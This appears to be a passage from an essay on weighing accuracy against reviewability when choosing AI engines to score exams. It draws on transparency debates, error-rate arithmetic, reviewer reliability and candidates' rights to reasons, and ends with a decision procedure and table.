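Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that critics demand more transparency from AI than people can provide. People are often mistaken about why they made a decision and invent reasons afterwards. The reasons they give are still useful, because they are the few considerations that justify the decision. Zerilli and colleagues support a right to an explanation of automated decisions, but they want the explanation to give practical reasons of this kind rather than describe how the software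 works internally.

They object in particular to a 2018 report by a House of Lords committee, which wanted regulators to be able to require more transparent AI in some fields even if it was less accurate. The example supports this objection. If only half of the errors reach a reviewer, choosing the reviewable model leaves 95 more wrong scores for every 10,000 candidates, and those 95 people would have good reason to ask why transparency was put ahead of accuracy.

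In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill reduces the argument to two premises: opaque AI is at least as transparent as people, and if so, the worry that it should be more transparent is mistaken. This version goes further than what Zerilli and colleagues wrote, since they too wanted more transparency of a useful kind. But it helps locate the argument's weak point, the step from equal opacity to equal treatment. Two equally opaque markers may differ greatly in how easily others can question and correct them.

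Williamson discusses two replies of this sort. Jocelyn Maclure argues that the comparison covers only individual minds. A judge may be biased, but courts have procedures and appeals to limit the effect of any one judge's faults. Exam boards likewise have mark schemes, training and checks on markers because individual markers make mistakes. Adams adds that shared social norms help outsiders understand a person's decision, even if that person cannot explain it. An explanation that someone else finds may be as good as the marker's own.

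These replies are only partly convincing for exams. An exam board can check an engine in many of the ways it checks a marker, without understanding how the engine works. It can mix in responses with known marks, monitor the engine's averages and send appeals to someone else. Human marking isn't always answerable in practice either, because in most exams one person's mark stands and nobody asks for the reasons.

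Shared norms are harder to transfer to AI models. If an examiner tells a marker not to bunch marks in the middle of the scale, the marker understands the request and can ask what it means for a particular essay. Corsi and colleagues gave three current models that warning, and none improved. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* also disputes the claim that people and AI are equally opaque. Its title refers to regulative reasons, which matter in marking because they can guide what a person does next. A marker who writes that a reply to an objection earns two marks has a standard to follow in the next essay, and a supervisor can hold them to it. A model's written reason may not affect how it scores the next response.

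NCIEA's *Balancing Skepticism and Utility in Machine Scoring* notes that test makers tend to trust trained human markers and distrust machines that score differently, although they do not fully understand how the humans score. NCIEA concludes that test makers need explicit evidence that human scores are valid before using them to train or judge a scoring engine, which would raise the standard for human scoring without lowering it for AI.

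Günther and Kasirzadeh argue in *Algorithmic and human decision making* that some situations justify a higher standard for algorithms. For exams, the best reason for one is probably scale, since one engine's scoring patterns can affect every candidate. This justifies asking for more evidence about the engine, but not choosing one that produces more wrong results merely because people can read its calculations.

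### Errors that repeat

The break-even comparison counts every wrong score equally, so it can hide how errors are distributed among test-takers. Suppose half of the errors reach a reviewer, leaving 425 of 10,000 scores wrong with the opaque model and 520 with the reviewable one. If 200 of the 425 belong to a group of 1,000 second-language writers, that group has an error rate of 20%, compared with 2.5% for everyone else. If the reviewable model's errors are spread evenly, both groups have an error rate of 5.2%. Few people would call the opaque model fairer in this case, even though it makes fewer mistakes overall.

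Repeated errors can also strengthen the case for a readable model, because one repair removes many of them. Suppose half of the reviewable model's errors arise because it fails to recognise common ways of answering an objection. Reviewers would keep correcting the same label, and somebody would notice. Once the organisation had repaired the label and rescored everyone, the model's error rate would fall from 8% to 4%, below the opaque model's 5%, before any further review. Rudin saw interpretability improve accuracy in this way with the electricity data, and describes it as the trade-off in reverse.

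An organisation can find repeated faults even in an opaque model by altering responses and comparing groups, but repairing them is less predictable. In Habibullah and colleagues' study, fine-tuning on local marks made the models steadier, but prompt instructions often had little effect or created new errors. The organisation should therefore consider both how many errors each model makes on test day and how long its faults would take to find and repair.

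### When the reviewer is less reliable than the model

Reviewers also change right scores to wrong ones. With the correction rates in the example, reviewing every score reduces the opaque model's errors only if reviewers do this to fewer than 1.6% of its right scores (0.05 × 0.3 ÷ 0.95). For the reviewable model, the limit is 6.1% (0.08 × 0.7 ÷ 0.92). If reviewers wrongly change 2% of right scores, full review raises the opaque model's error rate from 5% to 5.4% but cuts the reviewable model's from 8% to 4.2%. The organisation would then do better not to review the opaque model's scores, so the fair comparison is between 5% for the opaque model without review and 4.2% for the reviewable model with it.

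A reviewer who is less accurate than the model overall can still help with selected cases. In Jain and colleagues' study, a majority vote of unassisted workers was right on 80.6% of all sentences and the AI on 87.7%. On the 280 low-confidence sentences, the workers were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. An organisation can check for the same pattern by comparing its reviewers' accuracy with the model's at each confidence level. If the model is more accurate at every level, these reviewers should not be changing its scores.

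Reviewable output might also let people catch a model's errors even when the model marks better than they do. Someone who cannot reliably grade an essay can still see that it has a conclusion that the model recorded as missing. But people may also be worse at checking marks than at marking the work themselves. The only way to find out which effect is stronger for a given test is to plant errors in the model's output and see how often reviewers catch them.

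As models improve, reviewers will have fewer errors to correct, so the benefit of review will be less likely to justify the risk of changing correct scores to wrong ones. If the opaque model's error rate fell below about 3.4%, it would be more accurate than the reviewable model even if reviewers saw every error the reviewable model made. An organisation that chooses a reviewable model has to keep improving it, or its candidates will eventually be scored less accurately than they would be by an opaque model.

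### A candidate's claim to reasons

Some arguments for explaining scores do not depend on the error rate. *AI Explainability Reconstructed* (2023), a legal paper, lists four functions of giving reasons: improving decisions, respecting people's autonomy, supporting due process and strengthening the decision-maker's authority. A nearly perfect scoring engine would weaken only the argument about improving decisions. A nurse who receives a correct failing score on a licensing exam still has to decide what to study and whether to appeal.

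*Justifiability and AI* uses a philosophical distinction that helps to separate two requests a candidate might make. A motivating reason is what led to a decision, and a normative reason is what counts in favour of it. "The engine deducted a mark because it found no reply to the objection" describes something like a motivating reason, while "The answer deserves 3 because it contains no reply" gives a normative one. Either statement could be true even if the other were false.

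An independent marker can provide normative reasons for an opaque model's score by marking the response and explaining the result. The organisation could do this on request. If 3% of 10,000 candidates asked and each request took ten minutes, the work would take 50 hours, compared with more than 800 for reviewing every response. Any disagreement between the marker and the model would also indicate a possible error.

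*Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability* goes further and argues that opaque AI could meet legal standards by producing good justifying reasons itself, adding that people also invent explanations for their own decisions. This standard is risky for marking because a fluent model may be able to write equally convincing defences of a 3 and a 4 for the same answer. The candidate needs to know which score the rubric supports, so someone has to check the justification against the response.

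Normative reasons do not answer every complaint. A candidate who suspects that the engine penalised her dialect wants to know what lowered her score, which she cannot learn from another marker's view of the essay. EU law may also entitle her to an account of the procedure actually applied to her data. The organisation can explain this more easily with a readable model. With an opaque model, it would have to test whether its explanations are faithful, and might not be able to show that they are.

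Candidates' claim to reasons therefore supports a reviewable model most strongly when only such a model can provide the reasons, or when the candidate needs to know how the engine reached the score. Otherwise, choosing a less accurate model would give everyone an explanation, but some candidates would receive wrong scores that the more accurate model would have avoided. It would be better to keep the accurate model and pay people to explain its results.

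### Choosing a model

An organisation can make the choice in this order:

1. Exclude any engine that the law or the regulator does not allow in the planned role, such as sole marker of a regulated qualification in England. Ofqual also requires marking to take account of all admissible evidence. Williamson points out that, without further tests, an exam board could not know whether an opaque engine had ignored the second half of an essay.
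2. Exclude any engine that treats groups or writing styles unfairly, unless the organisation can repair it. Reviewers of single scores are unlikely to notice such a pattern.
3. Measure both models on the organisation's own responses. Telling an error rate of 5% from one of 8% takes about 1,000 responses with reference marks. About 25 planted errors from each model would usually reveal a difference as large as 30% against 70% in what reviewers correct, but a difference between 60% and 70% would take about 350 from each.
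4. Calculate how many wrong results would remain under the review that the organisation can really afford, including right scores that reviewers spoil. Count separately the errors that would change a pass, a grade or an offer.
5. Choose the model that leaves less harm. If the difference is too small to measure, choose the reviewable one, because its faults are easier to find and explain.

The right amount of human marking then depends on the stakes, the task and the candidate's right to appeal:

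| Stakes and appeal rights | Short answers with listed points | Long essays and speech judged as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| The candidate can retake the test soon and get a re-mark | Reviewable model if the accuracy loss is small, with routed review and a random sample | More accurate model, with routed review and a random sample |
| The result decides a place, licence or visa, and a re-mark arrives in time | Reviewable model unless the trial shows that it leaves clearly more wrong results | More accurate model, with blind human marking near the boundary and human reasons on request |
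| The result decides as much, but no re-mark arrives in time | Reviewable model, with a person checking every response | Blind human marking of every response, with the model as the other marker |

The table supports using a reviewable model for short answers because reviewers can check individual points and the measured loss of accuracy is small. For long essays, a readable calculation helps the reviewer less, so there is less reason to give up accuracy for it. IELTS's *What automarking means for language test validity and integrity* lists organisation, the development of ideas and the nuances of communication among the things automated markers struggle to judge.

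Appeal rights determine who can correct an error after the result. A job applicant who never sees the scored answer cannot challenge the score, so the employer has to catch mistakes before issuing the result. Even a good appeals process mostly corrects scores that are too low. In a licensing test, an undeserved pass can harm patients or pupils who have no way to appeal, so the organisation needs to check passes as well as fails.

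The organisation could instead score every response with both models and send people the cases where they disagree. If the models' errors were independent, about 12% of all responses would go to a person (0.05 × 0.92 + 0.08 × 0.95), including the 92% of the opaque model's errors that the reviewable model scored correctly. Real models share many of their errors, as the three in Corsi and colleagues' study did, so the benefit would be smaller. The organisation can measure the benefit on the same 1,000 responses, and should repeat the comparison whenever either model changes.
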